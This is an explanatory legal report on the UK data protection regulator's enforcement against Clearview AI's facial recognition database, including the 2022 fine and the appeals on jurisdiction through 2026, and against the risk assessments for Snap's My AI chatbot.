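# The UK data protection regulator's cases against Clearview AI and Snap's My AI

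## The regulator's powers and the Clearview fine of 2022

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, brought two early cases against AI products under general data protection law, which governs how organisations may use information about people. In May 2022 it fined Clearview AI, a US company that sells facial recognition searches, £7,552,800 and ordered it to stop using the data of UK residents. On 19 October 2026 the Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on whether the ICO had the power to do this, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. No judgment had appeared by early December. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had not properly assessed the risks of its My AI chatbot. The ICO closed that case in May 2024 without an order.

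### The law and the ICO's powers

The law in both cases comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. The UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, for processing after 11pm on 31 December 2020. Clearview's conduct began before that date and continued after it, so the ICO applied the GDPR to the earlier part and the UK GDPR to the later part. This makes little practical difference, because the duties at issue are materially the same in both, and the Data Protection Act 2018, the UK statute that gives the ICO its enforcement powers, allows fines under either.

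Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. Personal data is information about an identifiable person, including photographs, and processing it means doing almost anything with it, even collecting or storing it. "Special category" data gets stricter protection. It includes data about health, ethnicity and sexual orientation, and any biometric data used to identify someone.

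When the ICO concludes that a controller has broken the rules, it can issue an enforcement notice, a binding order to take, or stop taking, specified steps with personal data. It can also impose a fine through a monetary penalty notice, either alone or alongside an enforcement notice. The company can comment first. The ICO sends a notice of intent before imposing a fine, and it can send a preliminary enforcement notice, with provisional findings and a draft order, before issuing an order. For breaches of the basic principles or of people's rights, the maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022) to Clearview sets out these powers and the requirement that any fine be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

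A company can appeal, normally within 28 days, to the First-tier Tribunal, a court-like body that reconsiders both the facts and the law. If the notice was unlawful, or if the ICO should have used its discretion differently, the tribunal must allow the appeal or substitute another notice that the ICO could have given. Further appeals go to the Upper Tribunal, on points of law only, and then, with permission, to the Court of Appeal. In Clearview's case, the respondent in the Court of Appeal is the Information Commission, the ICO's successor (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal*). The regulator does not enforce a fine until the appeals have ended, which in Clearview's case has now taken more than four years.

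### How the service works

Clearview is a Delaware company with its main office in New York, its servers in Virginia and no base in the UK. The First-tier Tribunal's *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023) describes its service in detail. The tribunal's main source was Thomas Mulcaire, the company's general counsel, who is not an engineer. The ICO called no witnesses, so the account is largely the company's.

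Clearview collects images with crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages automatically. They copy the images on public pages, including social media profiles, whether or not the images show a face. Clearview runs a general crawler itself and also uses outside contractors, whose crawlers each target a single site. Its own crawler follows robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away, but the contractors' crawlers do not. None of the crawlers can get past a password, so they do not copy photographs from private accounts. For technical reasons, Clearview also did not copy images from Snapchat or TikTok.

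Along with each photograph, Clearview stores its web address, any caption, and the link, name and description of the woman's profile. It also keeps whatever the camera recorded in the file, such as the date, time and shutter speed. Websites usually remove the location when someone uploads a photograph. Clearview searched 3 billion of its images and estimated that 2% still had it in January 2022.

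The software then discards any image without a face. For each remaining image, a machine learning algorithm computes a facial vector, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Similar faces produce similar vectors, which the software stores close together to make later searches more efficient. The photograph, the vector and the accompanying information are stored in three separate databases, linked by a shared identifier.

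Months later, a police force in another country uploads a picture of an unknown woman near the scene of a crime. The software computes a vector for this "probe image", compares it with the stored vectors and returns up to 120 thumbnails of the closest matches, in order of similarity. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber circle marks a weaker one. If no face in the database is similar enough, the search returns no results.

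Clearview doesn't tell the police who the woman is or give a confidence percentage, and its terms require clients to verify any identification by other means. But an investigator who sees the Leeds photograph among the results can follow its web address back to the profile. The tribunal saw examples of successful searches in which clients could find out a person's name, associates, occupation and whereabouts, and whether the person smoked.

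By October 2022 the database held over 20 billion images. The tribunal received an estimate that it was growing by 75 million a day, which would double it in about nine months. The number of images showing people in the UK is unknown, and Clearview told the ICO in July 2020 that it could not say. The ICO inferred that the number of UK residents in the database must be "very substantial", because nearly every British household is online and Clearview took no steps to exclude them. The tribunal found only that there would be some images of people taken in the UK, and did not estimate how many.

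Between June 2019 and March 2020, Clearview offered trials of its service to UK law enforcement and government bodies, apparently free of charge. They ran 721 searches, some of them repeats. According to the ICO, at least five law enforcement organisations took part, and some found matches for people of interest to them. The ICO took the trials as further evidence that the database held many UK residents, since a trial would otherwise have been pointless. The tribunal declined to speculate, because it had not been told why the trial ended and a shortage of British faces was one possible reason. Clearview has not offered the service in the UK since. When the ICO acted, the company's clients were abroad, in the United States, Panama, Brazil, Mexico and elsewhere, and all of them did criminal law enforcement or national security work.

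### The investigation and the alleged breaches

The ICO and its Australian counterpart opened a joint investigation into Clearview in July 2020 (Clifford Chance, *ICO proposes to fine Clearview AI £17 million*, 2021). On 29 November 2021 the ICO announced that it provisionally intended to fine the company "just over £17 million" and to order it to delete UK data. The charity Privacy International, which had made submissions to the ICO about Clearview, celebrated the announcement in *Victory! The ICO provisionally issues £17 million fine* (2021). Elizabeth Denham, the outgoing Information Commissioner, said that Clearview might still be processing "significant volumes" of UK people's information without their knowledge (Privacy Laws & Business, *ICO may fine Clearview AI Inc over £17 million*). The final notices, issued under her successor, John Edwards, are dated 18 May 2022, and the ICO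 (2022) announced them five days later.

Clearview had no UK base, so the ICO relied on Article 3(2)(b), which covers processing related to monitoring people's behaviour in the UK. It reasoned that Clearview's clients monitor people when they run searches, and that Clearview built the database to make those searches possible. It treated Clearview as the sole controller of the database because clients have no say in what goes into it. For each search, it treated Clearview as a controller alongside the client.

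The tribunals have so far ruled only on whether the ICO had jurisdiction, which Clearview disputes, and not on the breaches the ICO found. The First-tier Tribunal expressly left the breaches for a later hearing, and the Upper Tribunal sent the case back for that hearing in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025). In its response to the provisional notices, Clearview argued at length about jurisdiction but offered no separate defence on the breaches, which the ICO took as acceptance that such a defence would be "hopeless". Clearview denied the breaches in its later appeal.

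Under the basic principles in Article 5, processing must be lawful, fair and transparent, and in the ICO's view Clearview's was none of these. The woman in Leeds does not know that the company copied her photograph, and she would not expect it to end up in a worldwide database for police searches. To the argument that people choose to make their pictures public, the ICO replied that somebody else often posts them, and that nothing suggested Clearview would delete its copy if the woman later made her profile private. Article 5 also forbids a controller to keep identifiable data for longer than it needs, and Clearview had no policy on when to delete anything.

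Under Article 6, a controller needs a lawful basis, such as consent, for any processing. Article 9 adds a further condition for special category data, which includes facial vectors because they are biometric data. The controller must show that it meets both requirements, and Clearview had put forward neither a lawful basis nor an Article 9 condition.

Because Clearview collected photographs from the web rather than from the people in them, Article 14 obliged it to tell those people what it was doing with their data. They could get this information only by contacting the company and asking. The ICO considered that this also affected their rights under Articles 15, 16, 17, 21 and 22 to see their data, correct it, have it erased, object to its use, and avoid certain decisions made by automated means alone. Nobody could use these rights without knowing about the database, and anyone who did know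 had to send Clearview another photograph of their face so that it could search for them. The ICO considered this requirement a disincentive. Clearview had once let UK residents ask for their images to be removed, but it had stopped by the time of the notices.

Article 35 requires a written risk assessment, called a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), before processing likely to pose a high risk to people. The ICO found that Clearview had never carried one out for UK residents' data.

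Some of these failings look fixable, since a company can write a retention policy or a risk assessment. The lack of a lawful basis is more serious, because without one Clearview is not allowed to keep UK residents' data in its database, however well it documents what it does.

### The order to delete

The ICO's enforcement notice, *Clearview AI Inc. EN* (2022), ordered Clearview to delete the personal data of UK residents and to stop collecting and using such data from the public internet. It also barred Clearview from offering its service to UK customers. The law firm Willkie (2022) explained that Clearview would have to carry out a DPIA and submit the results to the ICO before resuming any of these activities.

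It is unclear how Clearview could comply. The law firm Linklaters, in *UK – Empty threats?*, called literal compliance technically impossible because nobody can tell from a photograph whether the person in it is a UK resident. The First-tier Tribunal also found that Clearview's technology cannot determine where a person lives.

After a US settlement of 4 May 2022, two weeks before the notices, Clearview blocked searches of photographs with location data from Illinois. It also decided not to compute vectors from images on servers with Illinois internet addresses, or from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. It could in principle build similar rough filters for the UK, but they would probably miss the photograph from Leeds, because few images carry location data and the address of a social media profile need not name a city. Because Clearview cannot tell whose faces it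 holds, it could be certain of removing every UK resident only by deleting nearly everything. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview was arguing in October 2026 that the order could end its business.

### How the ICO reached £7,552,800

The ICO calculated the fine by following the steps in its Regulatory Action Policy, its published approach to enforcement. The first step is to add any financial gain from the breach. Clearview had refused to disclose its turnover, and the ICO decided not to estimate the gain, so it added nothing at this step.

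It then added an amount for the scale and severity of the breach, taking into account that the processing had gone on since May 2018, was invisible to the people concerned and involved biometric data. It also cited its policy that regulatory action over novel or invasive technology can be expected to fall at the "upper end of the scale". Even so, the sum it chose, €9 million, was just below the middle of the available range in euros, where the fixed maximum is €20 million. At the exchange rate of 25 April 2022 it came to £7,552,800, which is further below the midpoint in pounds, £8.75 million.

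No other factor changed the fine. The ICO judged the breach negligent because Clearview appeared to sincerely believe that the law did not apply to it, but should have seen the risk that it did. The ICO counted the company's earlier removal of some UK residents from searches as some mitigation, and noted that Clearview had answered its enquiries on time, though not always fully. It made none of the further adjustments that the policy allows for aggravating factors, deterring others or hardship.

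The final fine was less than half the provisional one. The ICO wrote only that it had given the amount "further consideration" after receiving Clearview's comments. Linklaters found the final sum surprisingly low and complained that the ICO had given no reason for the reduction. Simmons & Simmons, in *UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fines Clearview AI £7.5m* (2022), attributed the reduction to some of Clearview's representations but did not identify which.

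Clearview had objected that the estimate of its turnover was capricious. In the penalty notice, the ICO replied that this no longer mattered because the final fine did not depend on turnover. The provisional figure may therefore have rested partly on an estimate that the ICO later dropped, but the ICO has not confirmed this.

Even after the cut, this was the third largest fine the ICO had imposed, by Simmons & Simmons' count. Clearview responded that any fine was "incorrect as a matter of law" because the ICO had no jurisdiction over it, Local Government Lawyer reported in *ICO imposes £7.5m monetary penalty on facial recognition database company*. The company appealed against both notices on 29 June 2022.

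## The Clearview appeals, 2022 to 2026

The appeals so far have concerned only the ICO's jurisdiction, which the First-tier Tribunal took as a preliminary point.

### Two questions of scope

The dispute is about two provisions of the GDPR. Article 2 sets the regulation's material scope, meaning the kinds of activity it covers. Article 2(2)(a) excludes data use that forms part of an activity "outside the scope of Union law", meaning EU law. Article 3 sets the territorial scope, which depends on where the organisation and the people concerned are. The ICO relies on Article 3(2)(b), and the parties disagree about what counts as "monitoring" people's behaviour in the UK and when processing is "related to" that monitoring.

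The ICO has jurisdiction only if it succeeds on both provisions. The UK GDPR excludes the same activities as the EU GDPR in a slightly different way, but the Upper Tribunal found no material difference between the two. The tribunal therefore worked mainly from the EU text, which is why a British case depends so heavily on the limits of EU law.

### Clearview's argument

Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops KC, put its case most fully before the Upper Tribunal in June 2025. She began with the company's location. British courts presume that a statute does not apply to foreigners abroad unless it indicates otherwise. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not make KBR, a US company with no presence in the UK, hand over documents held overseas. Proops accepted that Article 3(2)(b) has some effect abroad, but argued that courts should give it the narrowest territorial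 scope its wording allows, because breaches of the GDPR can bring large fines, mass claims and orders that close a business.

Proops also argued that Clearview does not watch anyone. She said that none of its staff can see the data, and that the software groups faces by their shape, not by what people are doing. If anyone monitors behaviour, she argued, it is the client who receives the search results. Clearview is no longer involved by then and cannot know whether a client has ever used the results to monitor someone in the UK. She said it would be unfair, and too uncertain, for a company's legal duties to depend on conduct it cannot see.

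Clearview's clients are foreign police forces, security bodies and their contractors. All sides agreed that comity, the principle that one state does not regulate another, prevents the ICO from regulating foreign states. Proops argued that regulating their supplier would have much the same effect. If the ICO controls which faces Clearview may hold, it also alters a tool that foreign police use to find suspects, and she called this regulation by the "back door". Accepting this argument would leave people in the UK with less protection, but she said that respect for other states required it. International law already leaves them without a remedy under the GDPR when a foreign state carries out mass surveillance itself.

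### The First-tier Tribunal's decision

The First-tier Tribunal heard the jurisdiction point in November 2022 and decided it on 17 October 2023. It agreed with the ICO about territorial scope, but Clearview won on material scope.

Neither version of the regulation defines "behaviour", so the tribunal suggested that a description of someone's behaviour will include a verb. A person's name, height or date of birth is not behaviour, but where they are, what they are carrying and whom they associate with can be. The tribunal held that clients monitor behaviour when they use search results to find out such things, even once. Identifying a person would not be enough alone, but clients generally wanted more than a name. In one example, a client used a search to work out where someone would be and apprehend them.

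The tribunal considered that Clearview did no monitoring itself, because turning faces into vectors and sorting them is a mathematical exercise that reveals nothing about behaviour. But it considered Clearview's processing "related to" its clients' monitoring, because the clients could not do this monitoring without the database and the database had no other purpose. Article 3(2)(b) therefore applied.

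The tribunal then considered the exclusion in Article 2(2)(a). It accepted the evidence of Thomas Mulcaire, Clearview's general counsel, that every client did criminal law enforcement or national security work. It reasoned that the activities of foreign governments are outside EU law, that Clearview's processing was therefore outside it too, and that the ICO had no power to issue the notices.

The tribunal never explained why Clearview should share its clients' legal status. Suppliers usually do not, and Clearview had based its own case at that hearing on territorial scope. The Upper Tribunal later called the conclusion "a non sequitur".

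The ICO announced in *Information Commissioner seeks permission to appeal Clearview AI Inc ruling* (2023) that it would challenge the decision. It received permission to appeal in January 2025.

### The Upper Tribunal on foreign states

Three judges heard the appeal in June 2025 and decided it on 6 October. They had allowed Privacy International to intervene, so the charity could make arguments without being a party. It supported the ICO but used a different legal theory, as Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Fine for Clearview AI was right, Privacy International tells UK appeal trial*.

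The judges considered three readings of Article 2(2)(a). The ICO argued that the exclusion covers everything beyond the EU's powers, including the activities of foreign states. Privacy International argued that it concerns only the division of powers between the EU and its member states, which have kept matters such as national security for themselves. On this view the article does not concern foreign states, because international law already puts them beyond the GDPR. Clearview, whose reading was the widest, argued that the exclusion also covers a private company whose processing "intersects" with the work of a foreign state. Proops said that when a police force uploads a picture and Clearview searches for matches, the two activities merge as "two sides of the same coin".

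The Upper Tribunal adopted Privacy International's reading. The EU's Court of Justice had repeatedly held that the exceptions in Article 2(2) must be read strictly. In 2020, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the court held that the GDPR covered Facebook's transfers of data from Ireland to the United States even though US security agencies might later use the data. That case did not settle Clearview's position, because Facebook had an EU base, but it showed that a foreign state's later use of data does not automatically take a company's own processing outside the regulation. The tribunal also took up Proops's own comparison of the EU to a members' club, writing that it would be strange for the club's rules to deal with people who had never joined.

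Proops objected that this reading made the exclusion redundant, since the division of powers was already settled elsewhere. The judges replied that the exclusion could reassure member states, which they called a modest but legitimate purpose. Clearview's reading would mean that EU legislators had protected foreign states' suppliers more than international law requires, and the judges found no sign of this in the text.

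They also did not accept that a search merges Clearview with its client. The client uploads a picture, Clearview searches its database and sends back results, and the client decides what to do with them. These are separate tasks, done one after the other, as in any exchange of data. Clearview had also collected and sorted the photographs long before the client arrived.

Comity might still have protected Clearview directly, whatever Article 2(2)(a) meant. A private body can sometimes share a state's immunity. In a 2007 case, the Court of Appeal held that a bank refining and holding gold for Mongolia's central bank was protected because it was the central bank's agent. But Clearview did not claim to be its clients' agent. It stressed its independence from them to argue that it had no part in whatever monitoring they did. The judges had seen no authority extending immunity to an independent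 company selling a service to a state. Proops also accepted that foreign states could do their police work without Clearview, which makes it harder to argue that regulating the company amounts to regulating them.

Some of Clearview's clients are private contractors. The First-tier Tribunal had treated them like the states they work for, but the Upper Tribunal found too little evidence that they were exercising a state's authority. Clearview had to prove this, because a company that appeals against an ICO penalty bears the burden of proof.

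### The Upper Tribunal on monitoring

The Upper Tribunal then went further than the First-tier Tribunal and held that Clearview itself monitors behaviour. The ICO's barrister, Jamie Susskind, had argued that a hotel with a CCTV camera in its lobby is monitoring people as soon as the camera starts recording, even if nobody ever watches the footage. The judges agreed, because the hotel makes the recording so that someone can look at it later if necessary.

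The judges applied the same reasoning to Clearview. Its crawlers keep gathering pictures, and its software arranges them by face so that clients can later investigate the people in them. The judges pointed to the results for one man, which filled more than 90 pages of the hearing papers. The results showed him repeatedly with the same child, performing a particular song, smoking, sitting in a car and carrying a handgun, and included more than one police mugshot. Clearview had gathered and sorted this material before any client needed to search for him.

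Proops had objected that Clearview sorts its images by face, not by behaviour. The judges thought this didn't matter, because anyone who wants to monitor people will file the information under each person. In their view, automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can be monitoring if it is done with a view to possible later profiling, by the same company or another. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests, behaviour or movements.

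The CCTV comparison is imperfect because a camera records behaviour directly, while Clearview copies pictures that other people have already taken and published. Clearview also has some support from a 2021 Court of Appeal decision on Walter Soriano's claim against a US news website, in which Lord Justice Warby said that merely creating a collection of data about someone's behaviour might not amount to monitoring. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, likewise say that not all online collection counts as monitoring. The Upper Tribunal accepted that gathering data is probably not enough by itself, but found that Clearview also analyses and sorts the data for a purpose that includes later investigation. The Soriano decision allows this conclusion but does not require it, because the court decided only that his claim was arguable.

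### The connection with clients' monitoring

The judges also gave a second, independent basis for territorial scope. They held that even if Clearview does not monitor anyone, its processing is "related to" monitoring by its clients. They read "related to" broadly enough to cover cases where one company does the processing and someone else does the monitoring.

The European guidelines give the example of a US health app that tracks users in the EU and stores their data with a separate cloud company. The cloud company comes under the GDPR because its work relates to the app's monitoring. Proops replied that such a company acts on the app's instructions, whereas Clearview is independent. The judges accepted that the cases differ, but found nothing in Article 3(2)(b) limiting it to the person doing the monitoring. Proops had conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" if the judges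 decided the point on the ordinary meaning of the words.

Clearview did not know about its clients' individual investigations, but that did not help its case either. Its "Lunch and Learn" marketing materials promoted the service as a way to learn about people as well as identify them, so Clearview knew in general how clients would use it.

Clearview also argued, more technically, that if foreign police are outside the regulation, their monitoring cannot bring Clearview inside it. Proops called the ICO's approach a "jurisdictional hokey-cokey" because it excluded monitoring under Article 2 and then brought it back in under Article 3. The judges disagreed because the police remain outside the regulation throughout and the notices concern only Clearview's own processing.

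The ICO had warned that, if Clearview were right, a UK police force using the service would have to follow a separate set of data protection rules for law enforcement, but Clearview would not be subject to those rules or to the GDPR. The judges said that Clearview's approach could produce "surprising results", though they did not need to decide whether this result was absurd. In *Clearview and the long arm of the law*, Privacy International warned more generally of an "untenable legal gap" if states and their private suppliers could each escape oversight by relying on the other.

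Every search compares the client's picture with Clearview's whole database, so the First-tier Tribunal thought it inevitable that searches process the vectors of people in the UK. It was less sure that those people appear in the results, because foreign police mostly investigate crimes in their own countries, but it still concluded that clients had probably monitored the behaviour of people in the UK. The Upper Tribunal held that the First-tier Tribunal was entitled to infer this from the size of the database and the international nature of some crime. If Clearview itself monitors people when it collects and sorts their pictures, the ICO does not need to show that any client found them.

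### What the Upper Tribunal ordered

The ICO won on three of its four grounds of appeal. On the fourth, it argued unsuccessfully that the First-tier Tribunal should have considered the free trials Clearview gave UK police and government bodies in 2019 and 2020 as a separate source of jurisdiction. The penalty notice had relied on the trials, and the ICO's barrister had asked Mulcaire about them. But the ICO had left this argument out of its 77-page written response and later submissions, so the judges held that the First-tier Tribunal made no legal error by not addressing it. They did not decide whether the trials could have given the ICO jurisdiction.

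The Upper Tribunal set aside the 2023 decision and told a new First-tier panel to decide the rest of the appeal on the basis that the ICO had jurisdiction. It did not restore the fine, so headlines such as Bloomberg Law's *UK Court Upholds Most of Enforcement Against Clearview AI* (2025) are misleading. The judges upheld most of the ICO's grounds of appeal, but did not consider whether Clearview had broken the rules or whether £7,552,800 was the right amount. They also left the new panel to decide Clearview's argument that regulating it over a tiny amount of UK processing would be disproportionate.

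### The Court of Appeal

On 19 December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case over three days in October 2026 (case number CA-2026-000226).

The public account of the grounds comes from Privacy International's written argument, as Rijo reported it. The charity is again supporting the regulator, so this is an opponent's description of Clearview's case. It identifies three issues:

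1. whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK;
2. whether Clearview's processing is "related to" monitoring by its clients;
3. whether that processing escapes the UK GDPR because it is part of a service to foreign states.

According to Privacy International, Clearview claims no exemption for its own monitoring, so its appeal fails if the court decides, on the first issue, that it does monitor people. Burt reported during the hearing that Clearview was arguing its technology does not monitor behaviour.

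To defeat the ICO's jurisdiction, Clearview must win the first issue and either the second or the third. Winning the second would mean that no monitoring connects the company to the UK. If it loses the second, it can still argue on the third that serving foreign states exempts it.

### One search under each reading

In the example of the woman in Leeds whose public photograph Clearview copied, a foreign police force investigating a crime in its own country finds the photograph in a search. It follows the link to her profile to learn where she lives and whom she knows. The ICO cannot act against the police force under any of the readings. The table shows whether it has jurisdiction over Clearview under each one.

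| Reading | Does Clearview monitor her? | Is its processing related to police monitoring? | Does serving a foreign state exempt it? | Does the ICO have jurisdiction over Clearview? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-tier Tribunal, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Upper Tribunal, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Court of Appeal: Clearview loses the first issue | Yes | Makes no difference | Not claimed for its own monitoring | Yes |
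| Court of Appeal: Clearview wins the first issue but loses the other two | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Court of Appeal: Clearview wins the first and third issues but loses the second | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Court of Appeal: Clearview wins the first two issues | No | No | Makes no difference | No |

The two tribunals also differ about when monitoring starts. In the First-tier Tribunal's view, it began when the police used the results to learn about a person's life, and there would have been no monitoring if they had wanted only the person's name. On the Upper Tribunal's reading, Clearview was already monitoring a person once it had collected their photograph and indexed it by their face, even if no police force ever searched for them.

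The answer could be different if a private contractor ran the search. An exemption for services to foreign states might not cover that search, since the Upper Tribunal found no proof that the contractors were exercising a state's authority. Clearview could therefore win on the third issue and still have part of its business within the ICO's jurisdiction.

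## Snap's My AI chatbot, 2023 to 2024

Snap has its headquarters in California but also has a London office and a UK subsidiary. Unlike Clearview, it accepted that the UK GDPR applies to its product, My AI, the chatbot it added to its messaging app Snapchat in 2023. The ICO and Snap disagreed about whether Snap had properly assessed the chatbot's risks. The fullest account is the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), which relies mostly on Snap's own descriptions of its systems. The ICO blacked out many of the numbers and some technical details before publishing it.

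### What My AI did with a message

My AI appears at the top of a user's list of chats. Users can send it text, pictures or voice notes. Its answers come from OpenAI's GPT, a large language model, which is software that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. A Snap document from April 2023 called the chatbot an "AI best friend".

In its early risk assessments, Snap gave the example of a user asking where to find the best Mexican food in town. Snap sent this question to OpenAI with some of the user's earlier messages, short summaries of past conversations, and the name and personality the user had chosen for the chatbot. It also told OpenAI whether the user was under 18 and, if the user let Snapchat use their location, which city they were in. Snap added its own instructions on how the chatbot should respond. OpenAI's model wrote a reply, which Snap checked against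 a list of terms. If the reply contained one of them, the user saw an error message instead.

Snap's software checked each message to My AI for "commercial intent", which a question about restaurants might show. When it found some, Snap sent Microsoft the message, the reply, the user's age group, an identifier and technical details such as the IP address, and Microsoft supplied an advertisement to go into the answer. Snap's contract barred Microsoft from using the data to profile users. But Snap also extracted keywords from the messages for advertising "across Snap's service", so a conversation with My AI could affect the adverts a user saw elsewhere in the app.

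Snap kept written messages to My AI and its replies until the user deleted them or closed the account, and kept the accompanying technical data for up to 180 days. Snapchat deletes messages between friends by default, and Snap tells users that it does not scan them to choose adverts. A teenager used to disappearing messages could easily miss that Snap handled My AI conversations differently.

### From launch to the preliminary notice

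Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and released My AI to subscribers of Snapchat+, its paid service, on 27 February. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 made up about 25.5% of Snapchat+'s average daily users in the UK in March, but about 35.5% of My AI's daily users between 1 March and 18 April.

On 19 April Snap opened the chatbot to all its UK users. My AI had "several million" UK users, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). The figure of 21 million in reports of the case is the number of people who used Snapchat as a whole each month.

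Snap had asked the ICO for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda, but the two did not meet until 20 April, the day after the full launch. The ICO then asked Snap to answer eight questions it had published for companies using generative AI, and on 17 May it asked to see the chatbot's DPIA. Snap declined, calling the DPIA a "live document" and saying it would rather answer the questions first.

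Two days later, the ICO issued an information notice, a demand that Snap had to obey. On 26 May Snap provided a version of the DPIA dated that day. On 31 May it sent three earlier versions, dated 24 February, 13 April and 19 May, with parts blacked out. Snap said these parts were sensitive internal links and not material to the inquiry, but it supplied complete copies on 5 June.

The ICO told Snap on 23 June that it was investigating, and issued the preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October. It provisionally found that Snap had broken Article 35, which requires an adequate DPIA, and Article 36, which can require a company to consult the regulator before it starts. If made final, the notice would have required Snap to stop using UK users' data for My AI until it had written a new DPIA and the ICO had confirmed in writing that it complied. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, described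 a "worrying failure" to assess the risks to children and other users. Snap replied that My AI had gone through "a robust legal and privacy review process", according to The Independent's *UK data watchdog issues Snapchat enforcement notice over AI chatbot*. On 17 October, the First-tier Tribunal ruled against the ICO in the Clearview case.

Snap sent written arguments on 3 November and a fifth DPIA on 22 November, and its executives and lawyers attended a hearing at the ICO's offices on 14 December. The ICO made its final decision on 21 May 2024 and published it on 19 June (ICO, *Other decisions*, 2024). An update to Werner's 2023 article, *UK's ICO Issues Notice Against Snapchat's AI Chatbot*, wrongly dates the decision to July 2025 and mentions periodic compliance reports, which the decision does not require.

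### The five DPIAs

Under Article 35(7), a DPIA must contain at least:

1. a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate;
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
4. the measures planned to address those risks.

The ICO provisionally found all four parts inadequate in the first four versions.

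Snap had not made clear in the description which data it used for advertising, how it used what it learned from conversations, or how long it kept each kind of data. It had also not clearly described the special category data, although its own log of problems with My AI's answers showed that Snap was handling data about ethnicity and sexual orientation. The fourth version referred readers to Snap's data science team for the number of users. The ICO also expected Snap to discuss public worries about generative AI, and pointed it to a *Financial Times* article and a warning that the technology could help cyber criminals.

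In the fifth version, Snap described the processing step by step and separated its own part from OpenAI's and Microsoft's. It gave user numbers and retention periods, and explained which employees could see conversations. It also acknowledged that messages might contain information about a user's health, politics or sex life, or about people who had never used My AI.

On necessity and proportionality, the ICO's main complaint was that Snap had not considered how talking to a chatbot differs from typing into a search box. People might tell a chatbot more. Snap addressed this in the fifth version and concluded that users would be "if anything" more tentative with My AI. That is hard to reconcile with the risk, which Snap listed elsewhere in the same document, that teenagers might overshare with the chatbot and rely on it for emotional support.

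The ICO accepted that Snap had considered the question and written down its answer, but did not say whether Snap's conclusion was reasonable. In a 2019 case about South Wales Police, the High Court had set a somewhat more demanding test, holding that a DPIA requires "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". The ICO quoted this test but made no finding on how users were likely to behave.

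The early risk assessments were short tables with one-word ratings and no reasons. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had failed to assess three risks: advertising aimed at teenagers, the large-scale use of special category data, and the chance that users, especially teenagers, would not understand what happened to their data. The fifth version covered these and other risks. For example, it considered whether users who did not pay for a subscription, and so could not remove My AI from the top of their chats, might think it was already using their data. For each risk, Snap explained its ratings and any alternative safeguards it had rejected. It also assessed the risks to teenagers separately against the 15 principles of the ICO's code for online services used by children.

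The safeguards in the early versions did not always match the risks. Snap had written that the dangers were "compounded" for 13- to 17-year-olds, but the first two versions listed no extra protection for them. In the first four versions, Snap claimed that internal policies almost eliminated the risk of someone tracking conversations, but did not explain what the policies were. In the fifth, Snap described specific protections for teenagers and explained that employees could see conversations only with individual, temporary permission.

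### One risk to teenagers

In the fifth DPIA, Snap considered the risk that My AI would show 15-year-old users inappropriate content, including advertisements. This might happen, for example, if one asked about drinking at a party. Snap rated the harm without safeguards as "probable" and its severity as "significant". Together, these ratings made the overall risk "high" on the ICO's recommended grid.

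Snap tells OpenAI when a user is under 18, so that the model can respond suitably on subjects such as alcohol. Parents can use Snapchat's Family Centre to see whether their child is talking to My AI. Snap concluded that these and other safeguards reduced the risk to "medium".

The safeguards have limits. Snap uses the lower of the age a user declares and the age it infers, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 19 is protected only if Snap guesses correctly. Parents cannot read the conversations, so they would not see a bad answer. Common Sense Media's *My AI*, a review by a US non-profit that rates technology for families, reported harmful or misleading responses to test accounts set up as under-age users, and found that these responses were unlikely to trigger the safeguards. The ICO reported no tests of its own. It was satisfied that Snap had given reasons for its ratings, which is a less demanding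 standard than showing that the safeguards worked.

Snap rated the risk from micro-targeted adverts lower because neither it nor Microsoft profiled users to choose the adverts inside My AI. Snap also used keywords from the conversations for advertising elsewhere in the app, which this reasoning does not cover.

### The duty to consult and the repeated error

The difference between "high" and "medium" matters because Article 36 requires a company to consult the ICO before it starts processing if its DPIA indicates a high risk that it has not mitigated. In each of the first four versions of its DPIA, Snap recorded that the risk to teenagers was still "high" after its safeguards and marked it as "accepted". It launched My AI without consulting the ICO.

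Snap said that this was a clerical error. In a witness statement with a formal declaration of truth, a senior executive said that Snap had decided at meetings between 22 and 24 February 2023 that the remaining risk to teenagers was medium. According to the executive, someone recorded the risk wrongly in the first DPIA, and nobody noticed as the mistake carried over into later versions. The ICO accepted this explanation and found no breach of Article 36.

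Snap's explanation may be true. People often copy old text into new versions of a form, and a company trying to hide a high risk would hardly write it down four times. But the ICO noted "some inconsistency" in what Snap had told it about the error and its DPIA process. It also pointed out that Snap had called the process "careful, thorough and rigorous", yet had apparently missed such an important error four times. Snap produced the last two versions after the ICO had asked to see the DPIA, when it had particular reason to read the document closely.

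The lack of specific protections for teenagers in the first two versions is also hard to reconcile with Snap's account. If Snap had already reduced the risk to medium, it should have been able to list the measures that did so. Snap said its detailed assessments were in other internal documents, but in its reasons for accepting the explanation, the ICO cited no record from February 2023 showing a medium rating. The finding therefore seems to rest largely on the executive's word.

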